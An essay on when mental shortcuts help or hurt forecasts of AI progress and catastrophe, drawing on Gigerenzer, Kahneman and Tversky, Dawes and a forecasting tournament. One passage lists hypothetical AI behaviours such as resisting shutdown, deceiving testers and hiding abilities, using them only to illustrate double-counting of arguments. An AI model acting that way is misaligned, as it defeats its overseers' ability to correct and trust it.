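# When cognitive shortcuts help and when they hurt judgments about advanced AI risk

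## What makes a mental shortcut good or bad?

A heuristic, or mental shortcut, is a simple rule for judging or deciding that ignores part of the available information. People use heuristics all day, including when they judge the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They extend a trend, go by whatever example comes to mind, trust a name they know, count the reasons on each side, or dismiss a claim because it sounds absurd. For about fifty years, psychologists have argued over whether such rules are mostly a source of error or mostly a sensible way to cope when nobody can calculate what will happen.

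In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) illustrated mental shortcuts with the way people judge distance. The more sharply a person sees an object, the closer it seems. Sharpness is a cue, meaning information that helps to predict something else. The rule has some validity because, within any one scene, farther objects do look less sharp. But people tend to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. Errors that consistently lean in one direction are cognitive biases, which psychologists define as systematic departures of judgment from a stated norm. Here the norm is the measured distance, which nobody disputes. In other cases the norm is far less obvious, and much of the debate has been about norms.

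In some situations, no exact measurement is available. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model. A roulette player, by contrast, knows every outcome and its odds. A couple thinking of opening a restaurant face deep uncertainty because they cannot list everything that might happen to the street, the rent and the public's taste.

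Judging AI risk can mean forecasting capabilities, estimating the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction, or choosing what to do about it. A capability forecast might be about whether an AI system will pass a certain exam by December, or when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Anyone can check the exam forecast in December. Past results can't confirm a probability of catastrophe, because the catastrophe has never happened, and extinction could happen only once. Choosing a policy depends on its drawbacks and on people's values as well as on probabilities. Households buy smoke alarms without working out the yearly chance of a fire. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 2% can sensibly favour a stricter law than someone who puts it at 20%, if the first person thinks the law would do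 little harm and the second thinks it would be ruinous. A shortcut that suits one of these tasks may therefore be no use for another. For example, extrapolating from past test scores might predict the exam result very well without helping anyone choose a law.

### Two ways to measure a judgment

*Foundations of Rationality* (Chater, 2025) calls rationality one of the most central and least well-defined concepts in cognitive science. Two research traditions have defined it in ways that lead to opposite conclusions about whether shortcuts are rational.

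Tversky and Kahneman founded the heuristics-and-biases programme, which compares people's judgments with the rules of logic and probability. In one of their experiments, participants read short personality sketches supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals. Some participants heard that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. The share of engineers is a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a chosen class of past cases, called the reference class. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer equal the odds before reading it multiplied by the strength of its evidence. Everyone read the same sketches, but the starting odds were 70 to 30 for some and 30 to 70 for others, so the final odds should have differed by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4. Participants gave essentially the same answers regardless of the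 mix. One sketch held no useful information (a man of 30, married, able, well liked), and people put his chance of being an engineer at one half, although they had correctly answered 70% or 30% when given no sketch. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people judge by resemblance to a type and ignore the base rate.

Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found AI research, had taken a different approach. He compared the mind and the environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, and held that understanding behaviour requires studying both and how they match. His own example of a heuristic was satisficing, which means setting a standard, looking at the options one at a time and taking the first that meets it, as a tenant might when choosing a flat. In the 1990s the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his group built a research programme on this idea. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer,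 2024), his account of the dispute as a participant, calls the programme's subject ecological rationality, the fit between a heuristic and the structure of the situation in which someone uses it. On this view, a heuristic is judged by whether it succeeds. A fielder can catch a ball by fixing her eyes on it and running so that the angle of her gaze stays constant. She doesn't compute the ball's trajectory, but it would be odd to fault her for that if she makes the catch.

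Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, define heuristics as tools that ignore information to make decisions that are "accurate and robust under conditions of uncertainty". Under this definition, a shortcut that failed would hardly count as a heuristic. A definition that doesn't assume success is safer, and they accept elsewhere in the essay that whether a heuristic reduces accuracy is an empirical question.

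### Small worlds and large ones

In arguing for heuristics, Gigerenzer relies on a distinction that the statistician Leonard Savage drew in 1954. Savage had supplied the axioms for expected utility theory, under which a rational person weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. He thought the theory applied only in small worlds, where the person knows every possible state of the world and every consequence of each act. He wrote that applying it elsewhere would be "ridiculous". Neth and Gigerenzer recall that he excluded even planning a picnic, because unexpected things may happen there.

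Gigerenzer further distinguishes risk, ambiguity and uncertainty. Risk is a small world with known probabilities, such as roulette. Ambiguity is a small world with unknown probabilities, such as a slot machine with an undisclosed bias. Uncertainty is a large world, where the list of possible states is itself incomplete, and he holds that no probability distribution is meaningful there, not even a subjective one. (Tversky and Kahneman use "uncertainty" more broadly, for any situation involving chance.) Even a well-defined problem can have too many possible solutions to check. For example, the number of round trips through 61 towns exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe, so nobody can find the shortest by comparing them all.

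The economist Milton Friedman rejected this distinction, saying that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. His view partly holds for AI catastrophe. A forecaster can always divide the future into two outcomes, catastrophe by 2100 and no catastrophe by 2100, and give them probabilities that add to one. But forecasters usually start by listing the ways things could go wrong, and in a large world that list leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. A forecast of next year's score on a fixed exam largely avoids this problem. The score has to land between 0 and 100%, so the forecaster's situation is closer to the slot machine than to the picnic.

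### Beliefs that fit together and beliefs that fit the world

A person's beliefs are coherent if they fit together, as when her probabilities for rain and for no rain add to one, and accurate if they fit the world. *Inquiry under bounds* describes what Edward Stein named the Standard Picture, on which rationality consists only of consistency or coherence. Tversky and Kahneman explicitly rejected that view, though people sometimes attribute it to their heuristics-and-biases programme. Internal consistency, they wrote, "is not enough". They imagined a gambler who thinks tails more likely after every run of heads. His probabilities for all the sequences of tosses could be coherent and still clash with his own belief that coins have no memory.

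Accuracy needs a measure, and forecasters use two ideas to build one. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: it should rain on about seven in ten of the days for which the forecast says 70%. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to what happens than to what does not. The Brier score, which bears the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both. For each forecast, take the difference between the probability p and the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all N forecasts:

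Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast whether an AI system will pass ten different exams within a year, and it passes five. Ana says 50% every time. Ben says 80% for five of the exams, of which the system passes four, and 20% for the other five, of which it passes one. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben distinguishes the exams the system is likely to pass from those it is likely to fail. Ana scores 0.25 and Ben scores 0.16. If Ben had rounded his forecasts to 100% and 0%, he would have been exactly right eight times and completely wrong twice, for a score of 0.20. That overconfidence would have made his score worse, but it would still have been better than Ana's.

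The same arithmetic shows that coherence can improve a forecast without making it accurate. Carla gives 90% to a pass and 20% to a fail, which adds up to 110%. Trimming both numbers by five points, to 85% and 15%, makes them coherent and reduces the sum of her squared errors whatever happens. The reduction is very small, from 0.050 to 0.045 if the system passes and from 1.450 to 1.445 if it fails. Dan's forecast of 10% for a pass and 90% for a fail is already coherent, but his squared errors add up to 1.62 if the system passes.

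Gigerenzer, Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig looked for evidence that incoherence harms people outside such examples. In theory, a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap until their money runs out. The three researchers found more than 100 studies reporting circular preferences but no evidence that anyone had lost money that way. They also searched over a thousand articles on other violations of coherence and found no evidence of harm to earnings, health or length of life. Gigerenzer calls this absence of evidence "striking", but experiments of this kind often take a few minutes, as he himself complains, and could hardly detect an effect on how long people live.

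How well calibrated people appear can depend on how a question is asked, which matters for surveys about AI. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values that a quantity had only a 10% chance of lying beyond. The truth lay beyond them 24% of the time, so this group looked overconfident. They then asked a second group for the odds that the truth lay beyond the first group's typical values. Events to which this group gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time, so it looked too cautious about the same facts.

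### What the two sides still dispute

The most famous dispute concerns a fictional woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of concern about discrimination. Of 88 undergraduates, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this ranking is mathematically wrong. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that "probable" in ordinary English can mean "plausible", and that some statisticians apply probability theory only to repeated events, which would exclude Linda's case. When people are asked instead how many of 100 such women are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error rate drops from about 85% to 20% or less. Gigerenzer also reran the engineers and lawyers problem by having participants draw the descriptions from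 a real urn themselves, and they largely stopped neglecting base rates.

These results show that people can reason well when the question has the right form, but they don't show that the original answers were right. Tversky and Kahneman ran a version with a die and real money that did not depend on the word "probable". Most participants bet on a longer sequence of rolls even though they could have bet on a shorter one contained within it. Gigerenzer points out that asking about frequencies largely removes this error too, but the participants who chose the longer sequence had still made the worse bet, because the shorter one appears whenever the longer one does.

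The argument over whether probability theory applies to single events matters for AI risk because an AI catastrophe would be a one-off event. If the theory did not apply, nobody could call a 5% or a 50% estimate mistaken. Gigerenzer does not seem to go that far. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* interprets him as accepting that norms for single cases may exist, but objecting that his opponents took them for granted.

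Each side concedes more to the other than its tone suggests. Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "quite useful" and said that they "sometimes" lead to severe errors, so Neth and Gigerenzer overstate the programme's position when they say it holds that error follows "inevitably". Gigerenzer (1991) called the rival programme an important transitional stage. He grants that frequency judgments can fail, and that Bayes' rule is likely to work in a stable world where the past supplies reliable starting probabilities. He also reports that about 80% of 1,000 gynaecologists did not know how to interpret a positive mammogram before he taught them, which is a clear error by the standards of probability. Some of the remaining friction comes from the word "bias", which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes, can be a description or a reproach. Beyond that, the two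 sides differ mainly over what to presume about an untested shortcut.

### How the dispute reached AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, brought the heuristics-and-biases programme into the debate on AI in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. His central claim was that thinking about existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, is subject to "all the same fallacies that prey upon thinking-in-general", with far more at stake. Higher stakes do not prevent the fallacies, he argued, because people do not make these mistakes on purpose. Experimenters had offered money for accuracy, in one case the equivalent of three months' salary, and this commonly failed to remove a bias.

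Yudkowsky's best evidence concerns calibration. In one study, people answered factual questions by giving ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. Out of 1,000 answers, the truth should have fallen outside the range about 20 times, but it did so 426 times. Gigerenzer's complaint about narrow norms barely applies here, since the answers were judged against facts. Yudkowsky said he had been overconfident too. He had once put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, and by 2006 this struck him as "complete gibberish". The forecast was coherent, but he could no longer say where the numbers had come from.

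Yudkowsky's case was weaker on the Linda problem. He wrote that the conjunction fallacy had "survived all experimental tests meant to disprove it", ten years after Gigerenzer had published the fall in the error rate to 20%. He also acknowledged that nobody had yet done experiments on existential risk, so his thesis extrapolates from telephone directories and dice to a much less well-defined problem. That extrapolation is reasonable, and I'd say it's the default, but it doesn't show which way judgments of the risk are wrong. Overconfidence can make an estimate of catastrophe too high as easily as too low, and Yudkowsky warned against looking for biases only in one's opponents.

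### Evidence that a shortcut helps

Showing that a shortcut helps requires stating it precisely enough that it could fail a test. Psychologists have used "representativeness" to explain why gamblers expect black after a run of red, and also why basketball fans expect another hit after a run of hits. Neth and Gigerenzer object that a label that fits both cases can't be used to predict which outcome people will expect. Once the shortcut is stated precisely, it has to be compared with a serious alternative, with both scored the same way on cases that weren't used to design either one. A simple shortcut can score better, partly because it requires estimating fewer quantities from scarce data, which leaves less room for error. A better score supports using the shortcut on other questions with the same structure, but gives much weaker support for using it on different ones.

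Forecasts of AI capabilities can be compared this way because their outcomes keep becoming known. For catastrophe, the evidence can only be indirect. A forecaster's record on resolved questions is some evidence of her care and calibration, but an excellent record on exam scores is weak support for her estimate of extinction. Rules for choosing a policy should be judged by the benefits and harms of the choices they lead to, across the futures that nobody can rule out. Most households would be right to keep a smoke alarm that goes off ten times over burnt toast for every real fire, even though its Brier score would be very poor.

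## Why can a rule that ignores information predict better?

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) fitted curves to London's temperatures on 30 days in 2000 and used them to predict the temperatures on the year's other days. The curves were polynomials, which can bend more often the higher their degree. Curves of degree 12 passed closer to the 30 sampled days than curves of degree 4 did, but degree 4 gave the best predictions for the other days. The degree-12 curves had overfitted, meaning that their extra bends matched chance features of the sample, such as an unusually mild day, which didn't help predict the rest of the year.

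Overfitting is one of two ways in which a method can go wrong, and statistics has an exact formula for how they add up:

Expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

If a method makes a prediction from each of many different samples of past data, its bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Its variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from that average, so it shows how much the prediction depends on which sample the forecaster has. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. Bias in this statistical sense is a property of a method, unlike cognitive bias, which is in a person's judgment.

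For example, a simple rule with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 has an error of 2² + 1 = 5, not counting noise. A flexible model with no bias and a variance of 9 has an error of 9, so the simple rule predicts better even though only the simple rule is wrong on average. Variance falls as data accumulate, often in inverse proportion to the amount of data. With nine times the data, the flexible model's variance, and so its error, falls to about 1. The simple rule's variance falls to about 0.1, but its bias is still 2, so its error is about 4.1 and the flexible model now predicts much better. The two would tie at twice the original data, with an error of 4.5 each.

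Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with an invented town whose true temperature curve is a degree-3 polynomial. When fitted to 30 noisy observations, a degree-2 polynomial predicted better than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only the degree-10 polynomial can match the true curve.

### Tallying and take-the-best

This debate has mostly been about two simple rules. Both use cues that are either present or absent to predict which of two options scores higher on some measure.

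Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and gives each cue the same weight:

1. Count the favourable cues for each option.
2. Choose the option with the higher count.
3. If the counts are equal, guess.

The take-the-best rule bases a choice on the most valid cue that separates the options. A cue's validity is the share of pairs it gets right among those it separates.

1. Rank the cues by validity.
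2. Look at the top cue. If one option has it and the other does not, choose the option that has it and stop.
3. Otherwise move to the next cue. If no cue separates the options, guess.

Here are both rules at work on three invented towns, where the aim is to say which of two towns has more inhabitants.

| Cue | Validity | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-division football club | 90% | yes | no | yes |
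| Regional capital | 80% | no | yes | yes |
| University | 70% | no | yes | no |
| Main-line station | 65% | no | yes | yes |
| Favourable cues | | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A and C both have football clubs, so take-the-best moves to the second cue and chooses C. Tallying also chooses C, by three to one. Between B and C, tallying has to guess, while take-the-best chooses C because of its football club. Between A and B, tallying chooses B, while take-the-best chooses A on the first cue alone.

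Whether A or B is more likely to be larger depends on how the cues relate to each other. If their errors are independent, the football club gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, and the other three cues give odds of 4 to 1, 7 to 3 and 13 to 7 for B. Those three multiply to about 17 to 1, so B has a 66% chance of being larger. But governments tend to put universities and railway stations in regional capitals. If the university and the station add nothing to the fact that B is a capital, tallying counts one reason three times. The combined odds from those three cues are then only 4 to 1 for B, and A has a 69% chance of being larger.

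### Equal weights against regression

The usual statistical alternative is multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits past cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared regression with putting the cues on a common scale and adding them with equal weights. It measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones.

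| What was to be predicted | Data | Regression, known cases | Regression, new cases | Equal weights | Human judges, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 and 0.37 |
| Later faculty ratings | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

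Dawes reports three separate comparisons of regression with equal weights, though he lists the grades data twice because two groups of judges made predictions from them. Equal weights predicted better in two of the three. Regression predicted better in the one with 861 patients, or about 78 for each test score, and its correlation there did not drop on new cases. With only nine students per measure, regression's correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on new cases. Dawes put the break-even point at 15 or 20 cases per cue.

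The human judges did worst in every comparison. Only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists did better than equal weights at telling neurosis from psychosis, and none did better than regression. Dawes thought this was because experts are good at picking out which facts matter but bad at combining them. Experts were still essential, because someone had to choose the cues and decide in advance whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. When Dawes and Corrigan kept those directions but chose the sizes of the weights at random, the predictions were still about as good as those of models built to imitate the judges.

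Weights matter surprisingly little. Suppose one person doubles the second of two cues before adding them, and another doubles the first. If the cues are uncorrelated, their totals still have a correlation of 0.80, as Dawes notes. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.93. The more the cues agree, the less weighting them well helps, and the harder it is to tell from a small sample which one predicts the outcome.

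### Twenty data sets

Dawes's comparison was slightly unfair, since he tested regression on new cases but did not put equal weights through the same procedure. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) corrected this in a larger contest that also included take-the-best. They collected 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, half of them from a textbook on regression. Each task was to say which of two things scored higher, for example which of two Chicago high schools had the higher drop-out rate. They fitted every method to one half of the data and tested it on the other. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages:

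| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Cues tried in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the known cases best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on the new ones, while take-the-best and tallying lost four each. All the methods were less accurate on the drop-out data. According to figures from the original chapter, cited by Collins in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, regression fell from 72% correct on the known cases to 54% on the new ones, barely better than tossing a coin, while take-the-best fell from 65% to 60%.

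On average, though, take-the-best beat regression by three points and tallying beat it by one. These margins are small, and they are interesting mostly because so few people expected them. When Gigerenzer's group asked experienced decision theorists to predict the result, the theorists guessed that take-the-best would do five to ten points worse than regression, and none guessed that it would win. The last row of the table shows that going through the cues in random order, which uses even less information than take-the-best, does worse than everything else, so ignoring information indiscriminately doesn't help.

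Regression is also a fairly weak benchmark by modern standards. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other flexible methods on city populations, and found that the flexible methods did better when they learned from more than about 40% of the cities. Brighton later pointed out that the test cases had included the cities used for learning, which rewards overfitting. When he separated them, take-the-best did better at every sample size.

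A rule can be exactly right on average about how a situation works and still predict worse than a rival. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a more laborious version that re-ranks the remaining cues after each tie. In an artificial world with uncorrelated cues, take-the-best had no bias, but the laborious version predicted better because its variance was lower. In a second artificial world, with highly correlated cues, take-the-best predicted better.

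### Predicting flu from last week's number

All these tests drew the new cases from the same pool as the old ones. Forecasting the future is harder because the pool itself can change. Google Flu Trends used people's Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. Google's researchers picked 45 variables out of 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. In 2009 the model missed the swine flu, which broke out outside the usual flu season. In response, Google raised the number of variables to about 160, but the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. By February 2013 its estimate was more than double the official figure (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014, *The Parable of Google Flu*). Google shut the service down in 2015.

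*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a no-change rule, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu will equal the share in the latest official report. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule missed by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends missed by 0.38. The no-change rule has nothing to fit, so it cannot overfit, and a new virus makes it wrong only briefly. If flu visits jump from about 2% to about 5%, the rule misses the jump and then forecasts about 5%. A model fitted to years of 2% may stay wrong for some time. *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Castle, one of the commentators, that in a simple model of this kind of change, the no-change forecast is unbiased just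 after an unnoticed shift, while the forecast that used to be the best possible is biased.

The study is weaker evidence for simplicity than it looks. A regression that also used only the latest official figure, but fitted two numbers to past data, did as well as the no-change rule. On the figures first released at the time, which a forecaster would have had, the regression was slightly better, with an average miss of 0.24 against 0.27 for the no-change rule. A different one-number rule, which used the figure from the same time a year earlier, missed by 0.73, much worse than Google. Using a recent and relevant number improved the predictions, and it made little difference whether that number was used unchanged or put through a regression.

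### Which conditions favour which rule

| Condition | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Few past cases per cue | Tallying and take-the-best over regression | Estimated weights would mostly reflect accidents of the sample |
| Cues that are positively correlated | Tallying and take-the-best over regression | Different weights give similar totals, and later cues add little to the first |
| One dominant cue | Take-the-best | The remaining cues could not outvote it |
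| Sudden, unpredictable shifts | The no-change rule | Older data describe a situation that has ended |
| Plenty of relevant data and a stable situation | Regression and more flexible models | Their variance becomes small, and simple rules keep their bias |

Here, "dominant" means that each cue's proper weight is at least as large as all the later weights put together. When that holds, take-the-best makes the same choices as the full weighted sum. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the four cues in the table of towns, A scores 8, B scores 7 and C scores 13, which gives the same three answers as take-the-best. With equal weights of 1, the weighted sum would not give the same three answers.

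A lot of data can still lead to poor predictions if most of it is out of date. Neth and Gigerenzer give the example of financial markets, where decades of prices may contain little information about current conditions, so dividing money equally among investments can do about as well as a calculated portfolio. Stability varies even within one field. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review that found economists were better than simple rules at forecasting government spending, which changes slowly, but worse at forecasting interest rates, which change faster.

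### Is it the ignoring that helps?

Statisticians have long known how to make a flexible method less sensitive to the sample it is fitted to. Ridge regression, for instance, uses every cue and pulls all the weights towards zero, which adds some bias but can reduce variance by more. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite it as a relative of their heuristics. But it also weakens their case, because it gets the same advantage without discarding any cues, and the classic contests compared simple rules with ordinary regression, which doesn't shrink its weights.

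In the earlier example, the simple rule had an error of 5 and the flexible model an error of 9. Combining them can produce a lower error than either alone. If their chance errors are unrelated, a forecast that gives two-thirds of the weight to the simple rule and one-third to the flexible model has a bias of 4/3 and a variance of about 1.4, for a total error of about 3.2. The weights are hard to choose, however. A forecaster with many past cases can try several weightings and keep the one that predicts best. A forecaster with five past cases will mostly be fitting chance patterns again, and might do just as well using the simple rule alone.

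There is some evidence that simple rules can also predict better than stronger methods than regression. One such rule predicts that an event will recur only if the last one was recent enough. In 60 data sets on events such as purchases, hospital stays and terrorist attacks, it was more accurate than random forests, a method that averages many decision trees partly to keep variance down. Gigerenzer worked on this study and several of the other comparisons, so results from groups with no stake in heuristics would be especially useful.

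Bayesians instead treat the pull towards particular weights as a prior, a belief held before seeing the data. Someone certain that all cues matter equally will tally whatever the evidence shows, while someone less sure will start near equal weights and move away from them as cases accumulate. On this account a heuristic is a very strong prior, and it does well when the prior is roughly true or there are too few data to improve on it. Gigerenzer would probably answer that nobody could justify the prior in a large world. Even if that is true, a person who tallies is still acting on one.

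Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, derives take-the-best from a Bayesian-style theory in another way. His ideal reasoner does not know how reliable its own evidence is. He proves that if the reasoner gives enough probability to extreme cases, it should stop after a limited number of its best cues, and that under a further condition it makes the same choices as take-the-best. The proof relies on the theory's penalty for committing more firmly to a view of one's own reliability. In standard Bayesian theory, free information never makes the expected decision worse, so anyone who rejects that penalty can reject the conclusion.

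Bogdan also tested a prediction of the theory by making seven language models reason at different lengths. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on questions without a settled answer, including one-off forecasts and moral dilemmas, but not on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger models, only a tendency in the two most advanced systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. This suggests that it may help to stop reasoning sooner on questions without a settled answer, though what counts as "accuracy" on a moral dilemma is open to dispute.

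### Does AI forecasting meet the conditions?

Some of the conditions that favor simple rules hold for AI. The cues are few and strongly correlated, since computing power, spending and test scores have risen together for years. Relevant past cases are also scarce. Decades of results from before large language models may be a poor guide to later systems, and transformative AI has no past cases. These are reasons not to fit an elaborate formula to the record.

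Tallying won't necessarily work, because it needs cues whose direction is known. Its good reputation also comes from tasks in which researchers could compare the count with outcomes. Predicting which of two companies will have the stronger AI model next year meets both conditions. More chips, more money, more researchers and a current lead each clearly favor a company, and the answer will be known next year. Anyone could test a tally on several years of such pairs, and it might do well.

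The direction of a cue is much less clear for catastrophe. Releasing a model's weights, so that anyone can run and alter it, helps outsiders find its flaws and also helps people who want to misuse it. More capable systems might be better at attacking computer networks or at defending them. Getting such directions wrong is costly, and a formula in Dawes's paper shows how costly. If M cues have an average correlation of r̄ with one another, then

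Correlation of the tally with the outcome = (sum of the cues' own correlations with it) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

Five uncorrelated cues that each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome give a tally with a correlation of 0.67. If the forecaster reads two of them backwards, those two cancel two of the others and the tally's correlation drops to 0.13, which is worse than using any one of the correctly read cues alone.

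Dawes recommended equal weights for some outcomes that nobody can measure. His example was admitting students who will eventually flourish in their profession, where we have a fair idea which qualities help. Admissions officers can also check their cues against grades and later ratings. But for AI catastrophe, the nearest measurable outcomes are small accidents and misuse, and people disagree about whether the causes of those would also cause a catastrophe.

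Take-the-best requires even more knowledge, because someone has to know which cue is most valid before they can stop at it. Computing power may well be the dominant cue for AI capabilities, but establishing that takes a record of cases in which the cues pointed in different directions. Such cases are rare when the cues rise together.

The lesson of the flu study applies only partly to AI. AI changes quickly, which is a reason to prefer recent data, but AI test scores mostly go up, while flu rises and falls. If a score rises by ten points a year, a no-change forecast for next year will always be ten points too low. Adding the latest change to the latest score removes that bias for as long as the trend lasts. In the flu data, the same adjustment reduced the average error only slightly.

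### Counting one argument several times

People who judge the danger from AI by adding up reasons can count overlapping evidence more than once, as with the town that has a university and a station. For example, they might list five arguments, that an advanced AI system might pursue goals nobody intended, resist being switched off, deceive its testers, gather money and computing power, and hide its real abilities. The usual versions of these arguments all depend on the premise that developers will fail to give the system the goals they intended. If that premise is false, all five lose most of their force.

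Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9, and finds each of five arguments persuasive enough to double the odds. If they treat the arguments as independent, the odds are multiplied by 32 and the chance rises to 78%. But if the five are versions of one argument, the odds should double only once, which gives a chance of 18%. Someone who reaches 78% in that case has judged the strength of each argument correctly but counted the same argument five times.

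Most real cases lie between these extremes. If we treat arguments as cues, Dawes's formula gives a rough idea of where. A tally of five equally good cues with an average correlation of 0.8 does about as well as 1.19 uncorrelated cues would. Adding five more cues of the same kind raises that figure only to 1.22. A long list of closely related arguments is therefore hardly stronger than a short one.

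Sceptics can make the same mistake. Past fears of new machines, failed predictions of doom, and the public's tendency to panic about technology are largely one observation about past alarms. A sceptic who halves the odds for each of the three divides them by eight, when the evidence may only justify dividing them by two.

This helps explain why the table lists correlated cues as favouring tallying, even though they cause problems here. When all the cues tend to agree, tallying ranks options well, because options that score high on one cue usually score high on the rest. Tallying can mislead when a cluster of related cues outweighs a separate one, as with towns A and B, or when someone treats the size of the count as the strength of the evidence.

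A sensible remedy is to group arguments by the premise they depend on and count each group once. The risk that terrorists use AI to design a pathogen belongs in a different group from the five arguments above, since it could happen with a system that does exactly what its user wants. Extra routes to disaster within a group still matter a little, because they make disaster more likely if the premise is true. But if the premise has a 30% chance of being true, the chance of disaster by all those routes together can't exceed 30%. New evidence for the premise itself can raise that limit. Three separate experiments in which developers failed to give a system the goals they intended would support the premise more than one experiment does, provided they didn't all share the same flaw.

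## Have simple rules forecast AI progress better than experts?

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, and others were experts in a field the questions covered. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, the correct answers to 38 of the questions were known.

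The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' forecasts with the no-change rule and with trend extrapolation, which forecasts that a quantity will keep changing at its past rate. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one who does better than 84% of the field. The median forecast did not beat trend extrapolation, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

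Knowledge and practice still helped. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But among the superforecaster and expert groups, the most and least accurate were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance.

A median cancels errors that point in different directions, but it can't remove an error that most people share. On AI, the participants shared a large one. Here are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on four questions:

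| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, because general improvements in language models contributed to all of them, so this looks more like one mistake than four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities as if the results were independent gives about 1 in 32,000, which is too low. But the results were still a bad surprise for both groups, though somewhat less so for the experts. Even if the four results always came together, the chance of seeing them all could not exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was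 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

### Rare events and slow variables

The institute thinks the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued. Questions about unlikely events can make the no-change rule look better than it is, because a rule that always forecasts "no catastrophe" has a perfect record until the first catastrophe. For example, if 20 independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 5% every time has the odds exactly right. But there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, in which case her Brier score is 0.0025 and the no-change rule, which says 0% every time, gets a perfect zero. If one event happens, she scores slightly better than the rule, with 0.0475 against 0.05.

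The climate questions probably helped the no-change rule too, because participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 for superforecasters and $3.50 for experts. But participants underestimated progress in AI, and a no-change rule would have underestimated it too.

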